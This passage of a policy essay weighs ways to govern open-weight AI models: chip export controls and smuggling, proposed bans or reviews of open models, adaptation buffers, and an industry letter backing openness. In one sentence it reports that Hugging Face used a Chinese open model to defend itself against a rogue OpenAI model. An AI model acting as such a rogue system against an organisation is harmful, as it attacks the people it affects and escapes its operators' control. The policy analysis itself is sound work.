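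Chips satisfy more of the six premises than weights do. Each chip is a physical object with a serial number, few companies can make the advanced ones, and a data centre with thousands of them is hard to hide. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) discusses an argument that states could verify AI agreements about as well as some nuclear ones if they concentrated on things like chips. But it notes that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive, and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

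Smugglers have already exploited this. According to Gomes, the US Justice Department broke up a network that had used falsified shipping papers to move at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At about $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, enough to repeat M's training run in roughly two months. UA.News' *US tightens controls on AI technology exports* (2026) reports that the Treasury and other agencies wanted to put a company called Megaspeed on a list of suspected smugglers. A senator has asked why Commerce did not act on a classified warning about the company in May. The suspicion is unproven, but investigators can count shipments. Chinese companies can also buy large numbers of chips lawfully or rent them abroad, a gap that BIS's November rule tries to close. Tracking chips does not show which model someone runs on them.

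### What people propose

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) argues that states should update the Wassenaar Arrangement to cover open-weight models that someone could fine-tune for help with nuclear weapons. In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues that the American government should review open models as well as closed ones and ban those that fail. He says a ban could be enforced because bad actors would need a site like Hugging Face or a large cloud provider, and American law can reach both. He adds that gun laws improve public safety even though criminals ignore them.

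This proposal requires much less tracing than an arms licence, since officials would watch a few hosts instead of every user. But they would have to act before publication. According to Lawfare, Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026 and released the weights on 27 July. Anyone who downloaded them that day can keep them permanently. MacCarthy accepts that American law can't easily reach offshore hosts, and proposes cooperation with China. That may be more plausible than it sounds, since Uren (2026) writes in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that in July Beijing was reportedly considering export restrictions on Chinese open-weight models.

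Others would put controls where suppliers can still enforce them. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model's weights once they publish them, so export controls work only at the right chokepoints. Anthropic says it would keep powerful chips away from authoritarian governments, stop large-scale distillation and require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but does not want to ban open-weight models as a category. Anthropic sells hosted access to closed models, so these policies would also suit its business.

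Chhabra put the American lead over China at six to nine months and said it could have been 12 to 18 months without distillation. An essay in Lawfare argues instead that three years of chip restrictions did not open a lasting gap and may have helped close it. Both claims are hard to check because nobody knows how fast Chinese developers would have advanced with more chips or without Claude's answers.

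Gomes also favours controls on chips, but as a way to keep weights open. He would have chips sign records of large training runs and report regularly to an oversight body. He concedes that older chips would lack these functions for years and that a government could misuse them to shut down computing it disliked.

Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, proposes that society build up defences during "adaptation buffers", the time between the first demonstration of a dangerous ability and its wide availability. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, argue for adapting because controlling diffusion becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and because it blocks good uses along with bad ones. The International Center for Law & Economics, in *You Can't Export Control the Future*, expects this work to look more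 like cybersecurity or fraud prevention than a nonproliferation regime.

Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that nuclear nonproliferation took a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military force, yet was only partly enforceable, and only because weapons need enriched uranium. Anthropic objects to relying on defence in biology, where a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly while a defence takes years.

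The best-known case for openness is a July letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. The signatories argue that closed models "can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". They accept that theft of technology is a problem but want "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for it. Nvidia and Microsoft also have a commercial interest in openness, because they sell the computing on which people run open models.

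Hugging Face gave the signatories a good example that same week. According to The News' *Nvidia, Microsoft and other tech giants back open source AI models*, the company said it had to use a Chinese open model to defend itself against a rogue OpenAI model, because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. Foreign customers have another reason to want weights they can keep. Gomes, who advises the government of Brazil's Federal District, cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips used for AI. Elsewhere, a hospital that can't download a model has to send its patients' data abroad to use one.

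### Facts that would decide between them

Supporters of model licensing and of chip controls both need to know how much computing power a dangerous model takes to run. If an attacker needs a server with eight H100s, officials can monitor the chips and the companies that rent them out. But if a compressed version gives nearly the same help on a laptop, those checks will miss the attacker, and only a decision made before the model is published can prevent misuse. Developers could measure the computing power needed by testing each new model at several sizes.

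The choice between licensing and adaptation depends on whether a licence would delay a capability for longer than defenders need to prepare. Such delays can be short. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Zhipu's model caught up with Mythos Preview at building exploits about five months after Anthropic had held Mythos back. Five months is enough to fix many software flaws but not to develop and distribute a vaccine, so the right choice may differ between hacking and biology.

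MacCarthy and the letter's signatories disagree about whom a ban would stop. After hosting sites remove a model, researchers could count the copies still in circulation and check whether criminals' tools still use it. If lawful companies stopped using it but criminals didn't, the signatories would have the better case.

Knowing which models attackers use could settle part of the dispute between people who want to control chips and hosted access and people who would spend on defence. Suppliers can catch some attacks that run through hosted models, but not attacks that run on downloaded copies. Incident investigators could record which model the attacker used after every serious breach. So far, only a handful of cases have been publicly reported, too few to estimate what share of attacks use each kind of model.

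Strict checks on hosted access also look worse if rejected customers download another model instead, as Hugging Face did. Substitutes are plentiful, and 60 percent of American token requests on OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, according to Uren. OpenRouter attracts people who shop around, so the figure doesn't show what a bank or a hospital would do after a refusal. Suppliers could find out by asking the customers they reject.

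Advocates of defence and advocates of openness, many of whom hold both views, agree that nobody can recall published weights. They may disagree about whether a developer should publish a stronger model, which depends on whether it would help attackers more than defenders. For hacking, a laboratory could test this by giving the model to one team that attacks a network and another that protects it. This is harder to test in biology, because researchers cannot release a virus to find out whether a vaccine would be ready in time.
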